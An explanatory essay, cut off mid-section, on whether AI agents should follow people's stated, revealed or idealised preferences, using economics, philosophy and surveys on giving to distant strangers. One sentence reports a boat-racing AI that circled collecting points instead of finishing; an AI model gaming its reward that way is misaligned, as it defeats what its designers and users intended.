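# Stated versus revealed preferences as the standard an aligned AI follows

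## What stated, revealed and idealised preferences are

AI alignment is the attempt to make artificial intelligence systems act according to what people want or value. Much of the field treats human preferences as the target. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the usual approach as inferring preferences from behaviour or feedback and then optimising for them. A chatbot can answer a question about cooking without a theory of what a preference is, but an AI agent, a system that books, buys or invests for its user over many steps, must make choices its user never mentioned, so it needs some measure of what the user wants. The available measures often give different results, most of all when the choice would benefit a stranger abroad, a person not yet born or an animal.

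The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which a particular person ranks one thing above another. Someone who prefers helping the poor, for example, must prefer it to an alternative, such as something else the same money would buy.

### Three measures of what someone wants

A stated preference is what a person says they want or would do, in a survey, an instruction or a conversation. A revealed preference is what a person's choices imply they want, given the options and prices they faced. An idealised preference is what the person would want after full information and careful reflection. For example, a man may say he wants to spend his evenings reading but watch television instead. If he had all the facts and thought it through, he might conclude that he most wants to sleep.

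Speech has a large advantage as evidence of preferences because it covers cases where people have no choice to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of preferring one configuration of Paradise to another. Much of what people want for the year 2300 is also beyond their power to choose, so asking them is one of the few ways to learn it. Some philosophers treat an answer as one more piece of behaviour, while others treat it as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind.

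Stated preferences can also be unreliable. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that they tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable replies. Even sincere statements can leave things out. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller meant the instruction but did not think to rule out such a layover.

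In economic terms, the traveller is a principal, meaning a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI acts. A principal-faithful AI reliably does what its principals want and adds no aims of its own. Much of the public worry about AI concerns systems that are not principal-faithful, and a separate literature, which includes *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), measures what the models themselves seem to prefer. But even a perfectly principal-faithful AI would have to work out what its principals want.

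The Stanford Encyclopedia explains idealised preferences by quoting the philosopher Richard Arneson. A person's "ideally considered preferences" are those they would have after thorough deliberation with all the relevant information, "in a calm mood, while thinking clearly and making no reasoning errors". The encyclopedia adds that there seems to be no easy way to get from a person's present preferences and circumstances to these. Surveys can record stated preferences and bank statements can record revealed ones, but nobody has a record of what a person would have thought under conditions that never occurred.

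### How economists read preferences from choices

Economists once explained decisions by the pursuit of pleasure, which they had no accurate way to measure. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by people's choices, without reference to their states of mind. He restated the idea in 1948, writing that "the individual guinea-pig, by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", provided that a consistent pattern exists.

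A shopper with $5 wants one packet of either tea or coffee. Tea costs $3 and coffee costs $4, and she buys the coffee. She could have bought the tea and kept an extra dollar, so her purchase reveals that she prefers coffee even at the higher price. If she had bought the tea, an observer could conclude only that she prefers tea and an extra dollar to coffee. She might still like coffee better than tea. If she had only $3, she couldn't afford the coffee, so buying tea would not show which she prefers.

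According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a person who buys a bundle of goods *x* at prices *p* reveals a preference for *x* over any other bundle *y* that would have cost no more, that is, whenever *p·x* ≥ *p·y*. Samuelson's test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference, says that someone who has revealed a preference for *x* over *y* must not on another occasion reveal one for *y* over *x*. A shopper who buys the coffee on Monday and the tea on Tuesday, with the same prices and the same budget, fails the test, because no single strict ranking explains both purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat later showed that if a finite record of purchases passes a related test that also covers chains of choices, then there is some utility function, a numerical score for every bundle, on which each purchase was the best the buyer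 could afford.

The revealed-preference method infers preferences from choices without considering the reasons for them, so a choice shows a preference only relative to the options, prices and beliefs of the moment. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples of how options matter, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the fruit basket. If the basket also held an orange, she would take the apple. She likes apples the same amount in both cases, but with the orange there, taking the apple no longer means taking the last of the fruit.

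Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) discuss workers who put all their retirement savings into their own employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so this choice could come from a cautious person who has the facts wrong rather than from someone with a taste for risk.

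The way an employer presents a choice can outweigh the worker's own preference. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed how workers joined the pension plan. When workers had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were members six months after starting the job. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, 86% to 96% were. In a lecture slide, Laibson (2010), a co-author of that paper, suggests that participation at a typical firm after a year might be 40% if workers must opt in, 50% if they need only tick a box, 70% if the firm makes them choose one way or the other, and 90% if it enrols them by default. All four numbers describe what people do, and Laibson asks which of them is the preference that policy should respect.

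The preference a person reveals can also depend on when she chooses, as Beshears and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose an investment lowers a person's well-being by 4 units and raises it by 6 one period later, and she gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. Well in advance, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so the investment is worth −2 + 3 = +1 to her and she plans to make it. When the day comes, the loss is immediate and the sum becomes −4 + 3 = −1, so she doesn't invest, and her conduct reveals the opposite preference to her plan.

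### A household with three figures

A hypothetical household earns $100,000 a year. It says in a survey that it ought to give $5,000 a year to poor people far away. It votes for a tax that would cost it $1,000 a year and send the proceeds to the same people, and it donates $300.

The $300 is a revealed preference. The $5,000 is a stated one, although the household said what it *ought* to give, and people do not always want to do what they think they ought to. The attitude–behaviour gap is the difference between the concern people express and the concern their conduct shows. For this household, it is $4,700 a year. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives this gap as one reason to doubt that an AI trained on people's preferences will also share their values.

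The vote is harder to classify. It is a choice, so in a sense it reveals something, but the household was choosing between different things. The difference involves public goods, which benefit everyone who values them, whether or not they helped pay. Street lighting is a standard example. Less poverty abroad is another, at least among people who care about it, since each of them gets what they wanted no matter who paid. People can therefore free-ride, enjoying the good while leaving others to pay for it. Samuelson, who thought well of markets at full employment, made an exception for public goods, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*.

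Suppose there are ten million such households. If one of them donates another $1,000, it gives up $1,000 and the poor gain $1,000. If the tax passes, the household still gives up $1,000, but the poor gain $10 billion because everybody pays. A household could consistently refuse to donate and still support the tax, much as the tea-drinker might switch to coffee if the price fell far enough. But a single vote hardly ever decides an election, so a household can also vote for the tax to express a view, with little effect on whether it has to pay.

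The household's records don't contain a figure for its idealised preference. With better information about what $300 does for a poor family, it might want to give $10,000. It might equally learn that the charity it supports achieves nothing, or decide after honest reflection that its duties are to people closer to home.

### Where these sit among the things an AI could follow

The most widely used classification of the options comes from Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that developers could align an AI with, of which only the first four are kinds of preference. The table sets his six targets beside the three kinds of preference and shows what each would mean for the invented household.

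| Target | What the AI does | Kind of preference | The household's giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Stated, taken literally | Whatever the order specifies, and nothing if the order omits giving |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | Stated, with interpretation | Depends on what the household had in mind |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | Revealed | $300 |
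| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | Idealised | Unknown |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | None | Possibly $0, unless giving improves the giver's life |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | None, though people state their moral views | $5,000 on the household's own account of its duty |

The step from instructions to intentions is the least controversial, because few researchers want an AI to take instructions too literally. Gabriel illustrates the problem with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish, and with a boat-racing game in which an AI trained to maximise its score circled collecting points and never finished the race. Researchers disagree more about the standards further down the table. Gabriel finds revealed preferences an inadequate guide and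 argues for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair. Such principles would leave room for a principal's directions within limits.

### Which figure should a faithful AI act on?

Suppose the household asks an AI agent to run its accounts "the way we would want". If the agent follows the bank records, it will keep giving $300. If it follows the survey answer, it will give $5,000, and the first bank statement may startle the household. An agent acting alone cannot deliver the $1,000 option the household voted for, because a private donation of $1,000 leaves out the other ten million taxpayers. The closest it could come is to offer to pay $1,000 on condition that the others do too.

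The agent could ask, but the reply would be another stated preference, and one the agent helped produce. If it opened with a photograph of a hungry child, it might get a different reply than if it opened with the mortgage balance. *Constructive Alignment* argues more generally that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with an AI. It adds that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only standard, a system that serves people well looks the same as one that has shaped what they want. The paper also holds that when preferences exist at several levels, it is unclear which level should have authority.

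The answer makes little difference to the household, because the gap between $300 and $5,000 is less than 5% of its income. But for the people receiving the money, the larger amount is nearly 17 times the smaller, and across ten million households the total would be $50 billion a year instead of $3 billion. There is also no reason to expect these shares to stay the same if AI made the household a hundred times richer.

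Principals can also correct mistakes that affect them. The traveller with the terrible layover will write a better instruction next time. But if the agent donates $300 when the household would on reflection have wanted to give $5,000, the bills still get paid, the household has $4,700 more to spend, and nothing prompts it to complain. A family abroad that might have received the money cannot instruct the agent, and a principal-faithful AI would act on the family's wishes only if its principals cared about them.

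Gabriel makes the same observation about future people. An AI that follows human preferences or interests will look after them only if people alive today care about them or have a stake in how they fare, and he expects that concern to weaken the further in the future they live. He also asks whether animals' interests count. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues argue that an assistant should answer to the competing claims of users, developers and society, and that its design should take account of people who do not use it. Society can press its claims through laws and elections, but the distant poor mostly vote in other countries, if they can vote at all, and future people and animals cannot vote.

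## Arguments over which preference an AI should follow

Strangers, future people and animals cannot complain when an agent misjudges how much its principals care about them, so trial and error will not show whether the agent should judge that concern by stated or revealed preferences. The question has to be settled by argument, and economists and philosophers were debating it long before AI agents existed.

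### Following what people choose

The case for revealed preferences has three premises. People give something up when they choose, so they have a reason to choose carefully. Choices are also hard to fake, since someone who wants to appear generous through their choices has to actually give. Finally, an AI that follows people's choices does not need to put its own judgement above theirs. If an AI ought to act on the best evidence of what its principals want, without overruling them, it should follow their choices. Gabriel rejects this conclusion but grants that evidence from choices is easy to obtain and lets an agent react in real time, before anyone has told it what to do.

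His practical objection is that any record of behaviour fits too many explanations. AI researchers often assume that people are more likely to choose an option the more they value it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out and criticises the standard version of this assumption, in which the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)). *U* is how much the chooser values the option, and *β* is how reliably she picks what she values.

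Suppose a woman gives to one in ten of the charity appeals she receives. The odds of her giving are 1 to 9, so *β* times the difference in value between giving and refusing must equal ln(1/9), or about −2.2. If *β* is 1, giving is worth 2.2 units less to her than refusing. If *β* is 10, the difference is only 0.22 units and she is close to indifferent. If *β* is −1, giving is worth 2.2 units more to her than refusing, and she tends to do the opposite of what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favouring simpler explanations cannot exclude readings like this last one, absurd as it sounds. To rule it out, an AI needs an assumption about how rational people are, which it cannot get from her choices.

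Choices also give little evidence about what people prefer in situations they rarely face. Gabriel gives the example of emergencies, and another is having a hundred times one's present income.

Even if an agent knew exactly what its principal's choices revealed, Gabriel sees no clear reason why it should follow those preferences. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction or impatience. They also have preferences about how others live, and a few want to see others fail painfully. People who have had little also learn to want little. Gabriel takes this point from the Indian economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone who has lived with misfortune may accept deprivation more easily than someone raised in comfort. An agent that planned for a poor farmer based on her past choices might keep planning for a meager life long after she could afford a better one.

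Choosing can create the preference it is supposed to reveal. *Constructive Alignment* reviews experiments in which people valued an option more after picking it, especially when they had no strong preference beforehand. A household that started giving $300 without much thought may now think $300 is the right amount.

Sen's best-known objection applies even to people who are neither mistaken nor deprived. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) distinguished sympathy from commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture makes you better off. If the knowledge leaves you no worse off but you think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is commitment. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare" (quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012), so people sometimes choose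 an outcome that they do not prefer in the ordinary sense.

The distinction between acting from commitment and acting to relieve one's own distress matters when an AI has to extend a pattern of choices to new cases. Suppose a woman reads about torture and donates to a group that campaigns against it. Her bank record would be the same whichever motive she had. If she donated only to relieve her own distress, an assistant could relieve it more cheaply by filtering her news. If she acted from commitment, filtering the news would defeat her purpose.

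Defenders of revealed preference answer that nothing in the method requires preferences to be selfish. *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, a blog post disputing the economist Tyler Cowen, states this reply in its title. If a person pays to oppose torture, then she prefers a world with less of it, whatever she feels. The method can record such choices as preferences, but Sen objected that a person with "one all-purpose preference ordering" has no way to distinguish between what she enjoys, what is good for her and what she thinks is right. He added that observing choices could not settle how much commitment matters without introspection and discussion as well.

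Still, someone who has repeatedly paid for a thing, knowing the facts and with nobody watching, very probably wants it, for whatever reason. Not paying is much weaker evidence that she doesn't want it, because it can also result from ignorance, habit, inattention or a badly designed form. The household's $300 is therefore good evidence that it cares about poor people abroad, but weak evidence that it cares no more than the amount suggests.

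### Following what people say

In 1981 the American philosopher Mark Sagoff described how his conduct conflicted with his politics. He had a corrupt judge fix a couple of traffic tickets, then helped to vote the judge out of office. He bought drinks in disposable bottles but urged his state senator to ban them. He loved his car and hated the bus, but voted for candidates who promised to tax petrol to pay for public transport. His car had an "Ecology Now" sticker and leaked oil wherever he parked it. He wrote of his interests as a consumer that "I have contempt for—although I act upon—those interests".

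Sagoff's *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* argues that people try to get what they want for themselves as consumers, but try to achieve what they think is right for the community as citizens. These aims conflict, so a policy cannot serve both. Sagoff remarked that three will never be the square root of six, however much people would pay. He thought the same applied to citizens' judgements, which are views about what is right and cannot be settled by price, and he concluded that these judgements should prevail on public questions.

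His further reason concerned respect. Analysts who weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation ask people what they would pay for clean air or safe workplaces, but they do not ask economists what they would pay for the belief that policy should be efficient. They let economists give reasons for their views while asking everyone else only for a price. An AI would make the same mistake if it took the household's $300 as the household's answer to what rich people owe the poor, because it would be treating a moral opinion as a measure of how strongly the household desires something.

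Sagoff also quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who thought that people's market and political preferences were inconsistent with each other. Marglin noted that an economist who took only market choices as real would be led to an "authoritarian rejection" of the preferences people express in politics. This damages the third premise of the case for revealed preferences, because an AI that follows what people buy overrules them whenever they have said they want something else.

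Some of Sagoff's examples prove less than they seem to. A man who buys disposable bottles and wants them banned may be free-riding, in which case his two wishes don't conflict. In Resources' *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving*, the economist Raymond Kopp replies that preferences can include ethical concerns about the state of society, so economists don't need a separate citizen. *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994) accepts many of Sagoff's arguments against cost-benefit analysis but locates the conflict within a shared culture that values both nature and consumption. People have to decide between the two as citizens. If so, we can't assume that the views people express as citizens will always favor the forest or the foreign poor.

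Sagoff's citizen also votes and lobbies, and stated preferences are weakest when people only talk. People can say they would give $5,000 without having to give it, and saying so makes a good impression. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), describes people who profess preferences because they think them fashionable or sophisticated. Some end up convincing themselves, and some no longer know what they really want. Harsanyi would not count such preferences at all. Even honest answers can be a problem, because, as *Constructive Alignment* notes, people's expressed preferences change with whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

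The best reply is that a stated preference can be dismissed as mere talk only when nothing follows from it. Telling a survey company that one ought to give $5,000 has no effect on one's bank balance, but telling an AI agent with access to the account does. A principal who knows that the agent will act on her words has reason to weigh the consequences, and she can speak to it in private, with no audience to impress. The household might then name a figure much closer to $300, but it would do so knowingly, and it could attach conditions that no list of past payments contains, such as giving more if its neighbours do. This reply applies to instructions but not to opinions that an AI gathers from surveys or old conversations, because the people who expressed them did not expect anyone to act on them.

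### Following what people would want on reflection

Harsanyi argues for informed preferences, his version of idealised ones, using the case of a man called Ron who has pneumonia. Medicine A would cure Ron, but he believes that medicine B is the right one and asks for it. People want most things because of what they believe about them, so when the belief is false, giving them what they ask for does not give them what they are after. An AI that aims to serve them should therefore correct for the error, and Ron should get medicine A.

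Facts alone will not make Ron generous, though. Gabriel points out, following David Hume, that full information and flawless reasoning are compatible with any goal, including cruel ones. To account for concern about strangers, Harsanyi relied on a different idealisation. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he gave each person two sets of preferences. Personal preferences guide everyday conduct and favour oneself, one's family and one's friends. Moral preferences are those a person has when she judges a society as if she had an equal chance of occupying every position in it. If the *n* positions bring levels of well-being *U*₁ to *Uₙ*, a rational judge would want the society with the highest expected well-being, which is the average, (*U*₁ + … + *Uₙ*)/*n*.

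The gap between the two sets of preferences can be very wide. Suppose one person earns $100,000 and another earns $1,000, and that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume. Moving $1,000 from the richer person to the poorer one lowers the first person's well-being by about 0.01 units and raises the second's by about 0.69. Anyone with an even chance of being either person would want the transfer. The richer person, who knows which one she is, will want it only if she gives the stranger's well-being more than about 1.5% of the weight she gives her own.

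According to *Amartya Sen's commitments*, Sen objected that Harsanyi supplies two orderings but no rule for choosing between them when they conflict. An AI looking at a household's accounts has the same problem. Sen proposed that people also rank their rankings. Someone who enjoys lamb but wishes she liked vegetarian food more has such a higher-order preference, and she may order lentils because of it. An assistant could ask her which of her preferences she would rather live by, but that would help only if she had an answer.

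Harsanyi's formula also leaves open who counts among the *n* individuals. He acknowledged that maximizing average utility and maximizing total utility can favor different choices when a policy changes the size of the population. Adding people whose lives are good but worse than average raises the total and lowers the average, and he preferred the average. An AI would need this question settled before it could plan for future people on its principals' behalf. It would also need to know whether the equal chance of being any individual includes a chance of being an animal.

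Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed in 2004 that an AI follow an idealised version of humanity's collective wishes. In his starting example, someone picks box A because she thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense she wants box B. His "coherent extrapolated volition" is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agree and hold back where they diverge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how anyone would put such a principle into practice.

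The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden doubt that people always have a true preference to extrapolate. Behavioural economists commonly remove the errors from a person's choices and treat what remains as her true preferences, a practice the three call "preference purification". They think it assumes that each of us contains a perfectly rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell. A cafeteria customer, for example, might take cake when the cake comes first at the counter and fruit when the fruit comes first, without holding any false belief or making any mistake in reasoning. If neither choice is an error, then removing her errors still leaves her preference dependent on the order of the food.

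Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that these corrections bring in outside values. To correct a preference, somebody must decide what counts as full information and which conditions distort a choice, and a ranking of options doesn't settle either question. The problem is acute for charitable giving. One designer could call a photograph of a hungry child relevant information that the household had been avoiding, while another could call it manipulation, and they would reach very different conclusions about what the household would prefer if it were informed.

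That discretion makes the charge of paternalism serious. Sagoff's essay gives a good example, though he did not intend it to be about AI. Radioactive waste from the atomic bomb project was buried near Lewiston, New York, and parents at a meeting there spoke of their fear of leukaemia. A speaker told them that if they knew the scientific facts and decided in a free market, they would choose to live near the site. He later called them neurotic. The speaker had, in effect, used an idealised preference to set aside a stated one, which suited the people who owned the waste. A company that builds AI agents could set aside any user's stated preferences in the same way when that suited the company.

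Harsanyi's defence is that each person has the final say on what he really prefers. If a drug addict concludes after careful thought that he should quit, and seeks treatment, then quitting is his real preference even on the days when he gives in. Continuing is his real preference if he concludes, after equally careful thought, that he is better off that way. Harsanyi mentions Freud, whose choice no outsider's list of what reasonable patients want would have predicted. In his last and very painful illness, Freud refused strong painkillers because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly.

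For an AI, this suggests treating an idealised preference as a guess to put to the principal, and acting on it only if she agrees. The agent tells Ron that B will not work and lets him ask for A. It tells the household what $5,000 would do in a poor country, along with the reasons for doubt, and waits for its decision. This answers most of the charge of paternalism but gives up much of what made idealised preferences attractive, since the agent ends up following a stated preference formed under better conditions. It also does not help when principals will not take the time to listen, as may be true of most people when the subject is the welfare of distant strangers.

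### Dropping preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think all three measures capture the wrong thing. They argue that people construct preferences from more basic values and social norms, often on the spot. These preferences change over time, conflict between contexts and leave some options unranked, and some are morally unacceptable. In their view, preferences cannot be the ultimate standard for an AI because they need so many corrections based on values outside them. They conclude that an AI should follow the norms appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms.

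They argue that much current practice already fits this description. When a company pays people to compare two chatbot answers, it asks which answer is more helpful or more truthful. The raters judge how well each answer meets a standard, and they need not want either answer for themselves. For a general assistant, the relevant standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits it is unsure what its user wants. When two options are hard to compare, it helps her decide without pretending to know which is best. It gives weight to her values even over her immediate requests, and it respects other people enough to refuse to harm them.

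One of their examples shows how negotiated norms protect third parties. If asked, most users may say they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories. A developer who adds up those answers learns what users would enjoy but nothing about the writers' claims. A negotiated norm could give copyright holders a veto.

Role norms are better at forbidding harm than at settling how much help to give. Everyone agrees that a good accountant does not steal from strangers for a client. But no professional code specifies what share of the client's money should go to famine relief, and an accountant who picked a share herself would soon lose the client. An AI following the norms of that role would therefore have to rely on the client's wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, and regard this as separate from learning how to assist. But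 the assistant then has to decide whether $300 or $5,000 is the preference, so the dispute over stated and revealed preferences also arises under role norms.

Negotiation also has a gap, since future people and animals cannot take part. The paper's best answer is its suggestion that designers may give more weight to those a system could harm most, or even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. Someone could be appointed to object on behalf of those who cannot. Whether the other parties would agree to that depends on how much they care, which is a matter of their preferences.

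### Counting strangers twice, or not at all

Many of the preferences in these disputes are about other people's lives. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called them external preferences, in contrast to personal preferences about one's own share of goods and opportunities. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, each swimmer benefits from an admirer's preference as well as her own, and the theatregoers may lose only because they have fewer admirers. Gabriel cites Dworkin for the related danger that automatically counting people's preferences about how others behave will restrict those others' freedom.

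A small calculation shows the difficulty for AI. Suppose an AI manages a common fund for 101 principals by adding up everything they want. Each principal gives their own welfare a weight of 1 and the welfare of anyone else they care about a weight of 0.01. One hundred of them dislike the remaining principal, and each gives his welfare a weight of −0.01. All 101 also give a weight of 0.01 to the welfare of a woman who is not one of the principals.

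| Whose welfare | Total weight if external preferences count | Total weight if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| A principal the others care about | 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 | 1 |
| The principal they dislike | 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0 | 1 |
| The outsider | 101 × 0.01 = 1.01 | 0 |

Double counting does no harm by itself. If all the principals had a weight of 2, the AI would divide the fund just as it would if they all had a weight of 1. The harm comes from uneven concern, which here reduces a man to nothing because his neighbours dislike him. Dworkin's remedy of leaving out external preferences restores him to equality, but it also takes the outsider from 1.01 to zero, although every principal wanted her to do well.

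Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a similar line between welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own well-being, and all-things-considered preferences, which also include their moral views. They note that the usual mathematical argument for adding up preferences, also from Harsanyi, best fits welfare preferences. An AI that added up only welfare preferences would do nothing for anyone whose welfare was not included. Yudkowsky's proposal instead extrapolates the wishes of living humans, including external ones, so animals and future people get whatever those humans would want for them on reflection.

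One solution is to count outsiders directly. Gabriel thinks concern for distant future people is better founded on their own value than on the feelings of people alive now. If the AI gave the outsider a weight of 1 in her own right, it could exclude external preferences and still take her into account. But unless the principals had agreed to that rule, the AI would be pursuing an aim they had not given it and would no longer be principal-faithful. A legislature or a developer could impose the rule, but would have to defend it to people who thought they were paying for an agent that would act for them.

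A better reply, at least for private agents, is that Dworkin's worry concerns decisions between rival claims on something shared. When a household spends its own money, nobody is adding up claims. Its wish that a stranger do well is one of the things it wants, like a holiday or a new roof, and the agent can fulfil that wish without counting anyone twice. Malicious wishes would still need a limit. An AI that divides public money or advises a government is in the position of Dworkin's town, and there outsiders' interests need to count in their own right. With private money, what the stranger receives depends on how much the household cares, and on whether its agent judges this by the household's statements or by its spending.

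## Surveys: what people say they owe to strangers, future people and animals

An agent that follows a household's stated preferences would first have to decide what to ask. People can sound generous or indifferent towards the same strangers depending on the question, and these differences are often larger than those between countries.

### Strangers abroad

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, surveyed 63,788 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone. Interviewers asked each person to imagine they had earned $1,000, or a comparable local sum, and had to split all of it between two other people with the same standard of living. In one question, the two were a random stranger from the respondent's own country and a random stranger from anywhere in the world. On average across countries, respondents gave 37.5% of the money to the stranger from anywhere in the world.

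The paper turns such a split into a weight by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of the money received. Someone who gives $625 to the compatriot and $375 to the foreigner then gives the foreigner's well-being 375/625, or 0.6, of the weight of the compatriot's, which is a fairly mild bias. The question stipulated equal living standards, but many people abroad are far poorer than the average respondent in a rich country. Under the logarithmic assumption, a dollar does ten times as much good for someone with a tenth of the income, so a person with a weight of 0.6 should value a dollar for that poorer foreigner at six times a dollar for the compatriot.

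An agent cannot learn from this how much to give away, since the respondents could not keep any of the money. Boyer-Kassem and Duchene stress in *How to properly measure moral universalism* that universalism in this sense is distinct from altruism. It concerns how evenly people spread whatever altruism they have. Someone who gave away only two dollars a year, split equally between a neighbour and a foreigner, would count as a perfect universalist.

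Half of the respondents heard a version that asked them to do what they thought was morally right, which made almost no difference. Across all the questions, people gave 63.4% to the person closer to them in the ordinary version and 0.6 percentage points less in the moral one. So when doing the right thing costs them nothing, people say they would do roughly what they think is right. The household in the earlier example thinks it ought to give $5,000 but gives $300, and that gap probably has less to do with the recipients being foreign than with the money being the household's own.

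The same survey also asked whether the national government should focus on helping the poor at home "rather than the poor elsewhere in the world". On a four-point scale, the average answer fell between strong and moderate agreement, even among the people who had split their imaginary $1,000 most evenly. An AI would infer that its principals were nearly impartial if it saw only how they split the money, but rather nationalistic if it saw only their answers about government.

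Surveys about particular policies make people in rich countries look more generous again. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. The researchers asked about a plan to cap the world's carbon emissions, sell permits to polluting firms and share the proceeds equally among all adults on Earth. The plan would reduce extreme poverty and leave the average Westerner worse off, and the researchers told respondents what it would cost. In a yes-or-no question, 54% of Americans and 76% of Europeans supported the plan.

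One explanation is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Fabre and colleagues tested for it with a list experiment. They showed people several policies and asked only how many they supported, so nobody had to reveal a view on any one of them. Only some lists included the climate plan, so the difference in the average count gives the share who support it. That share was 62%, against 65% among people who answered directly, a gap small enough to be chance. They also asked whether people would sign a petition for the plan, with the results going to their head of state's office. Support did not change significantly in the United States and fell by 7 points in Europe, to 69%.

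These checks make it unlikely that many respondents were lying to the pollsters. They could still have been flattering themselves, or have answered before thinking about the drawbacks. Support was 11 points lower among Americans whom Fabre and colleagues first showed six arguments against the plan and three for it, though about half of that group were still in favour.

In *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, Fabre (2025) surveyed 12,001 people about the plan again, in eleven countries including Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia. This time respondents also learned how much prices would rise, and 55% accepted the plan, around 10 points lower than in the earlier results. The added information may explain the drop, but opinion may also have shifted in the two years between the surveys.

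Fabre also tested the suspicion that people support such policies only because they never expect them to happen. A random half of the respondents read about real negotiations on global levies and taxes. They were 7 percentage points more likely than the other half to think that large transfers to poor countries were coming. If the suspicion were right, they should have supported fewer of the proposed policies, but they supported slightly more. This is decent evidence against the suspicion, although thinking a tax is slightly more likely is very different from having to pay it.

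Support depends more on who pays. A tax on wealth above $1 million, with 30% of the revenue going to public services in poor countries, had 74% acceptance on the condition that all other countries joined. Support was lower for the statement "My taxes should go towards solving global problems", with 41% agreeing and 28% disagreeing, or about 60% agreement among those who took a side. An agent that knows its principal supports the wealth tax has learned something about what she thinks millionaires should do, but perhaps very little about what it should do with her own salary.

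### Aid budgets and competing causes

Fabre and colleagues found that most of their respondents overestimated how much their governments give in foreign aid. Most of those who were shown the true amount chose to give at least that much, and most of the others chose at least as much as they thought their government gave.

Suppose a woman believes that aid takes 5% of the government's budget and says it should take 6%, when the real figure is 1%. If her agent follows the number she named, it should support raising aid to six times its current share. If it follows the change she wanted, it should support raising aid by a fifth, to 1.2%. Her answer fits both readings, and she might choose neither if she knew the real figure. In principle, this is the easiest kind of flaw in a stated preference to fix, because the agent can tell her the real figure and ask again.

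When the researchers gave people the actual figure, 62% wanted more aid and fewer than 16% wanted less. But only 17% wanted an increase without conditions. Among those who attached conditions, 73% wanted to be sure that the money reached people in need, and 48% wanted other rich countries to give more as well. The second condition is consistent with people seeing poverty reduction as a public good and not wanting to pay for it alone. An agent that recorded only "wants more aid" would miss these conditions.

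A survey also lets people approve of one good cause after another without having to divide a limited budget. When Fabre and colleagues had respondents divide the revenue of a global wealth tax between poor countries and domestic health and education, they gave poor countries about a third. Fabre later offered one global item, covering education, healthcare and renewable energy in poor countries, alongside four domestic ones. The global share fell to 17.5%, a little below the 20% of an equal split. Only 13% of respondents gave it nothing, so most people wanted some of the money to go abroad, but how much depended on how many other options they were shown. An AI that manages a whole budget would therefore have to include every competing use of the money.

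Few people bring up the global poor unprompted. At the start of the 2025 survey, before respondents could guess its subject, Fabre asked open questions about their worries, their wishes, neglected issues and the greatest injustice of all. Money or the cost of living came up in 31% of the answers about worries and wishes. Inequality between countries, or hunger in poor ones, came up in about 3% of the answers about injustice and almost never in the others. An agent following stated preferences might therefore do almost nothing for people abroad if it waited for instructions, but it would hear a good deal of sympathy for them if it raised the subject.

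### Lives now and lives later

Regulators routinely discount the future costs of health rules but not the future lives those rules save, according to Resources for the Future's *Discounting Human Lives*. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) studied whether the public would discount those lives too. They surveyed around 2,600 households in Maryland, the Washington area and the United States as a whole in 1990 and 1991.

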